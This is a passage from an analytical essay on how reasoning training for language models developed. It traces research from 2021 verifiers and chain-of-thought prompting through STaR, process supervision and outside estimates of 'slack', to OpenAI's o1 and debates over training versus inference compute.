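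When they trained the small model to answer without writing out any steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. They also pointed out that one slip can ruin a whole solution because language models had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", a mechanism that reasoning training later provided.

By October 2021, OpenAI could collect 750,000 chains of thought, mark them automatically and use extra inference compute to achieve a gain that would otherwise have required a far larger model. But it used the marks to train a verifier rather than to reward the model that wrote the solutions. The verifier also helped only up to a point. With the small model, accuracy rose until the generator wrote about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, probably because a longer search turned up more wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

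Six months earlier, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks used the AlphaZero method, which searches a tree of possible moves, and a bigger tree takes more compute during play. On a 9 × 9 board, a player with ten times as much training compute could use about 15 times less compute during the game and play equally well. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, which an individual could afford to rent.

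The result surprised Jones, who had expected play to need so much less computation than training that computation in one could not easily replace computation in the other. His explanation was that a search during play has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

Leading researchers knew about this work. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the best-known study of how language models improve with scale, suggested the trade-off experiment. Jones also thanks Paul Christiano, whose argument for gradual progress the reasoning models would later test, and Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the verifier paper. But Hex has exact rules and a small set of legal moves, and nobody yet knew how to make a language model benefit from a long search in the same way.

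### Prompting and self-training

The next year's results suggested that language models could reason much better than earlier prompting had shown. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question, and the models then wrote out their own steps. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed OpenAI's verifier system without any extra training.

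Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model was benefiting only from having more tokens to compute with. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when it gave its answer before the reasoning, so the model evidently used the content of the steps.

They also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and judged 46 per cent of them almost correct apart from an arithmetic slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. A model that checked its work, as R1-Zero later did, might have repaired many of these errors. This is some of the best evidence that slack existed in early 2022, at least on school mathematics.

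Majority voting followed two months later and helped larger models more. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* reports that on GSM8K, voting added 3 percentage points for a model with 20 billion parameters, 11 for LaMDA and 18 for PaLM. It also raised the score of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model publicly available through an API, from 60.1 to 78.0 per cent. If these gains fairly measure slack, the slack was growing as the models improved.

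The closest ancestor of reasoning training appeared the same month. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and ran a loop:

1. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for every problem in a training set.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, it tries again with the right answer as a hint, and the program keeps any reasoning that now reaches it.
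4. The original model trains on everything kept, and the improved version starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues saw that this was close to reinforcement learning and wrote down the connection. If r is the reasoning, ŷ the model's answer and y the right one, the quantity to maximise is the expected number of right answers, and its gradient is the sum over problems of

E[ 1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

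The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the change in the model's parameters that would make this reasoning and answer more likely for problem x. Replacing the 1 or 0 with the advantage from GRPO gives essentially the update that trained R1-Zero, ignoring the clipping and the drift penalty. The practical difference is that STaR discards failed attempts, while GRPO uses them to make similar failures less likely.

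On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5 per cent after this training, compared with 73.0 for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K it scored only 10.7 per cent with STaR, and 5.8 per cent when fine-tuned to give answers directly. Its solutions usually had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones, and where they differed they tended to have fewer. A reader in 2022 would have seen no sign of the growth in length that R1-Zero showed nearly three years later.

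Others kept developing the idea. *V-STaR* (2024) also used the failures, to train a verifier like the one OpenAI had built in 2021. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, this raised accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent on common tests of code and mathematics with Meta's LLaMA 2 models. Another successor, Quiet-STaR, trained a model to generate short passages of hidden reasoning alongside every token it predicted. This activity is evidence against the view that the idea was neglected, although the experiments named here used models much smaller than the largest available.

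### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

By late 2022 researchers were arguing over what to reward. Outcome supervision grades a solution by its final answer, while process supervision grades every step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared the two on GSM8K, measuring how often the final answer was wrong. It also measured how often solutions with a right answer contained at least one reasoning mistake, which can't be detected by checking the final answer alone.

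OpenAI followed with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared sets of verifiers trained on identical solutions that differed only in how they were marked. For one set, a large verifier, standing in for human markers, judged each step. For another, the same large verifier judged the solution as a whole, and for the third, a program compared the final answer with the known one. The verifiers trained on step-by-step marks did best at every amount of data, and those trained on the final-answer check did worst. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the best result with step-by-step marking as 78.2 per cent on MATH, a very high score for mid-2023, since the best models had managed about 5 per cent when MATH came out two years before.

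This paper is usually cited as evidence that OpenAI was close to o1 in May 2023, and in a sense it was, but the results also made the simplest method that worked look less promising. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mathematics from checks of its final answers, the weakest form of marking in OpenAI's comparison. The findings are compatible because OpenAI was training verifiers to choose among finished solutions, while DeepSeek was training the model that writes them. But a research manager who read the paper in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that progress depended on paying people to mark individual steps. The project had needed 800,000 such marks, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

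As late as June 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) was looking for a way to produce step marks without people. This complicates the claim that the labs ignored an obvious idea. It was obvious that good reasoning should be rewarded in some way, but much less obvious that labs should drop step marks and train the model writing the solutions on final answers alone, for a very long time.

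### Outsiders measure the slack

People outside the large labs noticed individual tricks and also estimated how far extra inference could replace training. These estimates appeared in July 2023 in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research group Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces them. Where answers are easy to check, such as programs that have to pass tests, a developer could save up to three orders of magnitude of training compute by generating a million times as many attempts. Where answers are hard to check, repeated sampling could save one order of magnitude of training compute by using about one and a half orders of magnitude more inference compute. As a rule of thumb, each technique cut either training or inference compute by a factor of ten while increasing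 the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

Their table also listed how developers were using current models. The entry for both repeated sampling and chain of thought was "minimal inference compute". Villalobos and Atkinson saw a commercial reason for this, since a company with many users has to keep each answer cheap. But they concluded that, on some tasks, a user willing to pay could get GPT-4 to perform like a model larger than any in existence. They published this clear description of slack fourteen months before o1-preview.

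Their exchange rate between training and inference compute held up reasonably well. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later compared reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens as the larger one to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300). Jones had found a factor of 15 in Hex. The agreement is partly luck, because the systems and tasks have little in common and MIRI's models had already learned to use long chains of thought.

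*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) widened the survey to include tools, prompts, agents and fine-tuning. To compare them, it introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model without a technique would need to match the score of a model with it. With OpenAI's verifier, the small GPT-3 beat a version without the verifier that was trained with about 26 times more compute, so the gain was at least about 26.

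When the comparison was less exact, they interpolated. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a model with roughly 200 times more pretraining scored about 20 percentage points higher, and step-by-step marking added about 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the marking was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about eight, times more pretraining.

These are their estimates for the techniques closest to reasoning training and inference-time scaling:

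| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of pretraining compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 | none | up to 10× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| Marking steps instead of answers | about 8 | 0.001% | no change |
| Fine-tuning on a model's own checked code | over 22 | 0.04% | no change |

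The last row describes another method similar to reasoning training. In 2022 a group led by Haluptzok had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions in Python, and fine-tuned the models on those that worked. A model with 125 million parameters then beat a model with 2.7 billion that had not been fine-tuned this way. Much of the improvement came from checking the solutions. In a related experiment, in which a small model learned from a larger one's solutions, accuracy rose from 7.5 to 21.5 per cent without the check and to 38.2 per cent with it.

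Epoch AI summarised the survey as finding gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for under 1 per cent of the cost. This is roughly right, but it makes the techniques look more efficient than they were, because "cost" here covers only the computation for fine-tuning. It excludes the hours people spent marking steps and the computation for inference, which for the verifier was 200 times the usual amount per answer.

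The gains are also less certain than they look. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may come from benchmarks chosen to favor the methods being tested. The coding model was compared with models whose only training in writing code came from pretraining. Newer models gained less from chain-of-thought prompting. A large figure sometimes reflects only how little pretraining helps on a given test. Davidson and colleagues did not believe the result of one of their own formulas, which made cleaner mathematical data plus majority voting equivalent to 1.2 million times more compute on MATH.

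Slack of this kind was visible by the end of 2023, even if one heavily discounts the estimates that outsiders had published by then. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding and combining such techniques, but did not know how large the combined gains would be.

### Aschenbrenner's "test-time compute overhang"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to predicting what happened. In June 2024, three months before o1-preview, he argued in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* that there was "a large test-time compute overhang". He treated each token as a word of inner monologue. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred of them coherently on a problem, which he compared to a person having a few minutes to think. Assuming that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week, he drew up a scale:

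| Tokens spent on a problem | Human working time | Inference compute relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 1× |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10× |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 100× |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000× |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000× |

He thought models stayed at the top of the scale because they strayed from the task or got stuck when they wrote for longer. They had never learned to do otherwise, because people rarely publish a complete record of their thoughts over a month of work. Fixing this would take a new kind of training, but he suggested that "a small amount of RL" might be enough to teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions.

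He estimated the potential gain using the ratio from Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to one of training compute. At that ratio, four orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to 4/1.2, or about 3.3, of training compute. He rounded this to three and described it as very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He was right about the mechanism, as R1-Zero's training showed. He was also right about the timing, but he deserves less credit for that as a public forecast, because he had recently worked at OpenAI and mentioned that people were already working on models that think before they answer.

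"A small amount" was a guess. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 chip-hours, which is small beside a frontier pretraining run but far more than anything in the STaR experiments. He also guessed, in a conditional statement, that four orders of magnitude would equal three. This extended a result about small networks in a board game to language models, and to token counts that no model could then handle. The first reasoning models did not test his estimate, because it concerned millions of tokens and R1 used about 18,000 on the hardest competition problems.

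The human working times are even rougher. At 100 tokens a minute, 18,000 tokens would be three hours of thought, but AIME gives contestants an average of 12 minutes per problem. R1 needed many tokens to do what a strong student does quickly, so more tokens did not correspond to longer human tasks in the way the scale implies.

Aschenbrenner also offered a reason such slack might persist. The old way of training models was simple and naive, he wrote, but it worked, so nobody had tried very hard to do better. He was discussing how models learn from limited data, but the explanation also applies to reasoning. Some of his evidence points the other way, because it shows that developers were already using up slack in 2023, though not yet by the method that turned out to matter most. Between GPT-4's release and mid-2024, OpenAI's further training raised its score on MATH from about 50 to 72 per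 cent. On a set of tasks for AI agents from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, the score rose from 5 per cent for the GPT-4 base model to 20 per cent for the version OpenAI released and to nearly 40 per cent with later training and tools.

### Why visibility is not enough

The published record makes a strong case that the slack was visible, but the case is stronger for using more compute at inference than for rewarding a model's own reasoning. Work on verifiers and voting, together with Jones's experiments, gave readers good reason to expect large returns from more inference compute. The returns from rewarding reasoning looked modest. STaR added about five points on school mathematics, and GRPO added about five on MATH when it was first used in early 2024. To commit scarce chips to this approach, a laboratory would have had to bet that a bigger model and a much longer run would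 turn a small effect into a very large one.

None of this work establishes that the approach would have worked in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones produced fluent but illogical reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues could not get their training loop started with GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because the model solved too few problems to learn from. Many of the techniques in the December 2023 survey also worked only with large enough models. The papers don't cover failures that laboratories kept private, and simple ideas in machine learning can take months of engineering before they beat the baseline. A developer who had read and believed everything published by early 2023 might still not have known whether its best model was good enough for the training to work.

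## The view that the gains became available late and were taken promptly

Several of the researchers who published the early evidence of slack later helped build o1. OpenAI's list of 21 foundational contributors to the model includes Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who had trained verifiers on GSM8K in 2021; Hunter Lightman, lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*; and Jason Wei, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting while at Google. These researchers can't have overlooked their own results, so something else must explain the years between their papers and o1.

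One explanation is that reasoning training was a bad investment until about 2023. On this view, the labs behaved much as the efficient-market argument predicts. They tried the idea on a small scale, put most of their money where returns were higher, and changed course soon after the idea began to work. The proposed reasons for waiting are that base models were weak, the engineering was difficult, pretraining brought good returns, and long answers were expensive to serve. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

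### Weak models and difficult engineering

Training a model on its own correct solutions is expensive when it rarely produces them. If an attempt takes L tokens and a fraction p of attempts are correct, the model generates about L/p tokens for each correct solution. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs 50 times as many tokens per correct solution as one that solves it once in 20. If the price per token also falls tenfold between the two models, each correct solution costs 500 times less. Reasoning training could therefore go from prohibitively expensive to affordable within one or two model generations, even if ability and prices changed smoothly.

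In Latent Space's June 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, said that reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. He compared weak models to a pigeon, which could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better at it. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models that several sources put the threshold for benefiting from such training at models from about 2024. Brown, however, thought reasoning models could have arrived earlier than they did, and he denied that better base models were the whole explanation. Later experiments on older models bear on this disagreement.

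The engineering also took time. Soon after the release, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown pointed out that OpenAI needed years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, even though it was clear after GPT-2 that more data and more chips would produce better models. He thought reasoning models were similar, a simple idea that takes a lot of work to scale up.

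Published methods give a better sense of what this work involved. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's report on its own reasoning model, notes that earlier published work on this kind of reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results. Moonshot found that the quality and variety of the training problems mattered a great deal. The model's attempts at problems also varied widely in length, and a few long ones could delay the rest of the training. Moonshot therefore paused long attempts, saved them and continued them in the next round.

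Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, gives figures for the same bottleneck. The chips that updated the model sat idle about 75 per cent of the time while other chips generated attempts, and generating the attempts took 5 to 14 times as much computation as learning from them.

Some faults were harder to see. Labs often use one program to generate the attempts and another to update the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The size of each update depends on a ratio of such probabilities (the ρ in the GRPO formula), so small differences can make training unstable. According to Lambert, the Chinese company MiniMax traced one mismatch to low numerical precision in the model's last layer and fixed it by computing that layer at higher precision. A team that hit this fault in 2022 might have seen its training collapse and concluded that the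 idea was bad.

That plausibly explains how a good method can fail its first trials, but it does not show that anyone needed all this engineering to get started. MiniMax published its fix nine months after o1-preview. Lambert also describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a February 2025 project that got reasoning training to work with ordinary PPO, a simple reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. But its developers, unlike anyone working in 2022, knew the method could work, so when a run failed they had good reason to look for a bug instead of giving up.

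### Pretraining as the better investment

In 2022 a larger pretraining run was the safer way to use scarce chips. Researchers could predict roughly how much it would reduce a model's errors in predicting text, and it improved the model on almost every task. Published experiments with rewarded reasoning had raised scores on school mathematics by only a few points.

Brown recalled in the Latent Space interview that OpenAI put the vast majority of its resources into scaling up its existing approach, while some researchers looked for whatever would be needed next. Many of them were interested in reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of text before they ran out of chips, and wanted methods that learned more from limited data. Their interest had little to do with long chains of thought. Moonshot's chief executive shared their concern about data. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's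 CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he compares AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord, and says that the next generation has to unplug the data cord.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI turned to reasoning because pretraining had stopped yielding gains. In late 2024, The Information and other outlets reported disappointing results from larger pretraining runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, and Brown dates the decisive internal results to a year earlier. OpenAI's leaders may have anticipated the shortage of data, but the reported disappointments came too late to explain their decision.

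Fashion probably played a part too. Brown told Sequoia Capital that deep reinforcement learning had been the most popular topic in the field from about 2015 to 2019, and that many people lost faith in it once GPT-3 did so well without it. Their loss of faith was partly a sensible response to evidence, but GPT-3's success showed only that pretraining worked. It gave little evidence about what reinforcement learning could do for a pretrained model.

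### The price of long answers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $60 per million output tokens. R1 later averaged about 8,800 thinking tokens on competition problems, which would have cost about 53 cents a problem at that price. A 711-token answer, like GPT-4o's, would have cost about 4 cents. The standard version of GPT-4 was also limited to 8,192 tokens, including the question, so many of the longer chains would not have fitted.

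These were good reasons not to make long reasoning the default in a chatbot with a hundred million users, but weaker reasons not to build a reasoning model at all, because OpenAI later charged the same $60 per million tokens for o1-preview, including its hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI may well have been spending less per token by then. Still, in 2023 it could have sold a slow, expensive model to a few customers, which would have been the crude early version that Christiano's argument predicts.

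Token costs probably mattered more during research, because a lab that trains a reasoning model pays for millions of attempts, including the wrong ones, while a customer pays for one answer. Slow models also delay the next experiment. Brown noted that experiments get easier to repeat as models become faster.

### When switching pays

A lab with a fixed research budget should move money from pretraining to reasoning training when

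q × R / C > P / D

Here q is the chance that reasoning training will work at scale, R is the improvement if it does, and C is its full cost, including engineering and failed runs. P is the improvement the lab expects from spending D more on pretraining. R should account for the higher cost of serving longer answers.

In an invented example, another $100 million of pretraining reliably adds 10 points on some measure of usefulness, or 0.1 points per million dollars. A reasoning project costs $20 million and has probability q of adding 10 points, so the lab should switch when q passes 20 per cent. If its leaders put q at 5 per cent, the project's expected gain is 0.025 points per million dollars, a quarter of what pretraining offers. If one good experiment then raises their estimate to 60 per cent, the expected gain is three times that of pretraining. A lab can therefore rationally make an abrupt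 change of course even though the technology has hardly changed.

The same numbers make it much harder to excuse a lab that never ran the experiment, because even an idea too unlikely to justify scaling up is usually worth testing. Suppose a trial costs $500,000, which would have bought 0.05 points of pretraining. If the trial shows that the method works, the lab can move $20 million to it and gain 10 points instead of 2. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the trial's expected gain is 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points, which is eight times the pretraining gain given up to run it.

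Small trials are worth this much only if they are informative. If they would have detected a working method one time in ten, perhaps because the models were too small or the code had bugs, the value of a trial falls to 0.04 points and it is no longer worth running. Much of the disagreement between the first two views is therefore about how much a lab could have learned from a small experiment in 2022.

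Outsiders know few of the real quantities. R1-Zero's final run took about 101,000 chip-hours, or about $200,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is a small sum for a large lab, but it excludes the base model, salaries and every failed attempt. OpenAI has not published what o1's training cost, how much it expected from more pretraining in 2023, or how likely its leaders thought the project was to succeed. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the inequality held on a given date, only whether OpenAI acted as if it did.

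### What the researchers remember

Most of what is known about the work inside OpenAI comes from interviews given after it had succeeded. In late 2021, Brown, then at Meta, had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Brown said that language models would need some general way to reason and that finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be that hard to find. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for this purpose. By his account, they had some success but did not find a general method, and later work built on theirs. The Latent Space host mentioned a rumour that the project was called GPT-Zero, but Brown did not confirm it.

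Lightman joined OpenAI about two and a half years before the o1 interview and spent most of that time trying to make models better at mathematics. His team built several specialised systems. Brown told Sequoia Capital that much of the research in those years "didn't actually pan out", but that OpenAI's leaders kept paying for it.

Lightman was convinced when a model trained with the new method, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialised systems. In its chains of thought, he saw it detect that it was stuck, step back and try another approach. He had doubted that a model which only predicts the next token would ever do this. Brown was convinced at around the same time, which he places in October or November 2023, though he stressed that the evidence had built up gradually.

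After the results, OpenAI staff still argued about whether the gains would extend beyond mathematics and whether the company was putting too much into reasoning training. The company was smaller in 2023 and had less computing power, so scaling up that training meant taking chips from other projects, which made some people unhappy. The leaders went ahead, and o1-preview came out ten or eleven months after the results that convinced Brown.

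These accounts fit the return calculation well, but hindsight may have shaped them. The people who gave them had won the argument and had reason to remember early conviction and hard-won success. They also described no failed experiment in detail. They said that earlier attempts fell short, but not which models the team used, how long it trained them, or whether the attempts failed because the models lacked ability, the team had too little compute, or the code had a bug.

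### What reporters found at the time

Reports from 2023 and 2024 confirm parts of the timeline. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q*. A source said the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources, and that this made researchers very optimistic. The source also described a team, formed by merging the "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" groups, that was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit that he had witnessed a major advance within "the last couple weeks". This closely matches Brown's date, although Altman did not say what the advance was.

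The reports are weaker evidence of what Q* could do. Reuters could not verify its abilities, and its source put its mathematics at grade-school level. That would not have been new, since a public OpenAI model had already reached 78 per cent on GSM8K with majority voting in 2022. Perhaps the researchers were excited by how the model had learned, or by how it improved with more computation. Reuters also reported that staff had written to the board about the discovery. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* notes that the outlets reporting the letter had not seen it and that a source told The Verge it did not exist. Fortune (2023) relied on Reuters for the same story, so it adds no independent support.

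Better evidence came the next summer, two months before the release. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) drew on an internal document its reporters had seen in May. Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Two sources said they had watched demonstrations earlier in 2024 in which it answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could answer. The document set out plans for such models to browse the web and do research on their own. By the spring of 2024, then, OpenAI was planning products around the method.

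### What counts against this view

A defender of the labs can explain any delay by supposing that the costs were a little higher or the odds a little lower than they look. If OpenAI had released o1 in 2026, the same four reasons could have explained the later date. The view has to rule something out, and two kinds of evidence would count against it: a cheap, informative trial that nobody ran, and a successful result that nobody used.

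Lightman recalled that Brown asked several times during the project at OpenAI why they didn't let the model think for longer. They tried it, the model got better, and Brown looked at them as if to ask why they hadn't done so already. Brown says the team first tried longer thinking "at least as a baseline", after many discussions of how to produce backtracking directly. Although the trial was easy to run, this team of experts considered more complicated ideas first. But they ran it once Brown proposed it, so the delay may have been short.

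OpenAI seems to have been willing to fund small trials. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown described how a colleague, Alex Wei, proposed a new technique that later helped a model reach a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Many colleagues were sceptical, but they thought Wei should be free to pursue it, and support grew as the evidence did. If the company worked this way in 2022, somebody there probably tried early forms of reasoning training and got poor results. But the core team in 2025 had three people, and a method that depends on one enthusiast may go untried for a long time before such a person takes it up.

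It is harder to argue that OpenAI's rivals acted promptly. Reuters did report in July 2024 that Google, Meta and Microsoft were all experimenting with ways to improve reasoning. *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough*, a forum post from the time of the first Q* reports, says that DeepMind was working on AlphaGo-style tree search for its Gemini models, an approach that DeepSeek later tried for language models and could not get to work. But the rivals could read from November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising method for mathematics, and by July 2024 that it resembled STaR, which was already published. In an efficient market, investors act on news like this before the official announcement.

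A story told by Brown suggests that at least one lab did not pursue the gains promptly. A researcher who had seen the Strawberry models left OpenAI for a competitor before o1 came out, believing that former colleagues were overrating the models. After the announcement, the new employer refocused its whole research agenda on reasoning, and the researcher began to reconsider. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed lab, and a duty of confidentiality would have kept the researcher from explaining the method there. But the researcher had seen the results and misjudged them, which is hard to describe as a sound calculation about returns.

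The case for prompt action is therefore good for OpenAI after October 2023 and much weaker for its competitors. For 2022 and early 2023, it rests mostly on failed attempts that were never published. A dated record of a serious but failed attempt on a model from that period would support it. The case would be hard to defend if someone got most of the gain from a 2022 model by spending a few hundred thousand dollars on applying methods already in print.

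## The view that much of the gain was bought with more inference compute

A third view is that most of the improvement came from spending more on compute for each answer, and that the extra compute helps mainly where a program can check the result. The dispute over whether the labs were slow or prompt assumes instead that reasoning models gave them a large gain for little money. If the third view is right, there was little unused slack, and people who used a chatbot in 2023 were getting roughly what they paid for.

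A good deal of evidence supports this view. On competition problems, R1 used about twelve times as many tokens per question as GPT-4o. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled the largest collection of benchmark-running prices up to that time and concluded that much of the recent progress had required more expensive models. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against inference compute doesn't settle the matter. As the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, repeated guessing also produces a fairly straight line over much of its range when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Ord guessed that o1 does better than repeated guessing, since otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but the published data don't show how much better.

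### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

Ord later compared the slopes of the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both horizontal axes are unlabelled but seem to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives the values he read off the charts. Accuracy on AIME rose from around 20 to around 80 per cent with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, and from around 33 to around 66 per cent with the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and about 16.5 for training, roughly half as many.

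Suppose the training slope is exactly half, so that ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 15 points. The increase in tokens, k, that would add the same 15 points satisfies

30 × log₁₀ k = 15

so k is √10, or about 3.2. This is why Ord values a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning at roughly a threefold increase in tokens. By the same reasoning, the climb from 20 to 80 per cent, which takes 100 times as much inference compute, would take 10,000 times as much training. Ord checked this against OpenAI's training curve for o3 and against comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5, which broadly agreed.

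Even at this exchange rate, reinforcement learning was a bargain at first because the labs had spent so little on it. Suppose a lab has spent $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning, and spends $100 million a year answering questions. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold costs another $9 million, once. Tripling the length of every answer brings the same improvement but costs another $200 million every year. Once the lab is spending $100 million on reinforcement learning, the next tenfold increase costs $900 million, and longer answers are cheaper unless the model stays in service for more than four and a half years.

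Ord doubts that developers can choose between paying for training and paying for inference. He argues that reasoning training raises scores mostly by making long chains of thought useful, so the developer pays for both the training and the long chains. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, raising a score from 50 to 80 per cent makes every question ten times as expensive to answer.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that the gains come largely with longer output but gives little weight to the figure of 10,000. The figure rests on a few data points read from unlabelled charts, and a small error in the slope changes it greatly. With 16.5 points per tenfold increase instead of 15, it falls to about 4,300. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites one method that improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with added compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI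 also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost.

### Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain

A few weeks before Ord's work appeared, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from GPT-4o to o1. They plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

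Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as much pretraining triples the odds of a right answer. Lifting a model's score from 50 to 75 per cent raises its odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so the lift is equivalent to ten times as much pretraining. If ten times as much pretraining only doubled the odds, the same lift would be equivalent to about 38 times as much. If it multiplied them by five, the lift would be equivalent to about 5 times as much. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope of the curve relating pretraining to the odds, and Ho and Berg had few models to fit it to.

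Ho and Berg estimated the gain from GPT-4o to o1 at about 9 on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the estimate on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition, and with other OpenAI reasoning models in place of o1. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treating the newer model as the older one with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They thought this was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design on which all these models are built, at least on these tests. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were paired with.

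The gain looks less impressive once inference compute is counted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its "extended thinking" multiplies the output by another 10 to 20. Together that is 20 to 60 times as many tokens, or 1.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, for a gain worth one order of magnitude of pretraining. Reasoning training thus seems to have let developers trade training compute for inference compute at about the rates that Jones (1.2 to 1) and Villalobos and Atkinson (about 1.5 to 1) had already published. The new development was that this trade worked in a language model within a single chain of thought, on hard problems.

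A model with ten times as much pretraining would also cost more to run. If its developer divided the extra compute evenly between a larger network and more text, the network would be about 3.2 times as large and each token about 3.2 times as expensive, far less than 20 to 60 times. Someone with millions of questions to answer would have preferred the bigger model, if a lab had been willing to pay for the training run.

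Ho and Berg called their figures highly uncertain. The developers have not said which base models they used, and o3 may well derive from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data. The method also ignores the better pretraining techniques used in later GPT models, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the estimated gain too small. A large gain can also imply a pretraining run many times bigger than today's, for which there may not be enough text. Ho and Berg still thought the figures were fairly strong evidence of a very large algorithmic improvement on some benchmarks.

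### Training or longer answers?

Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which let Ho and Berg try to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. They counted the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as the effect of training, and the further improvement with thinking on as the effect of longer reasoning. The two effects were roughly equal. Since compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

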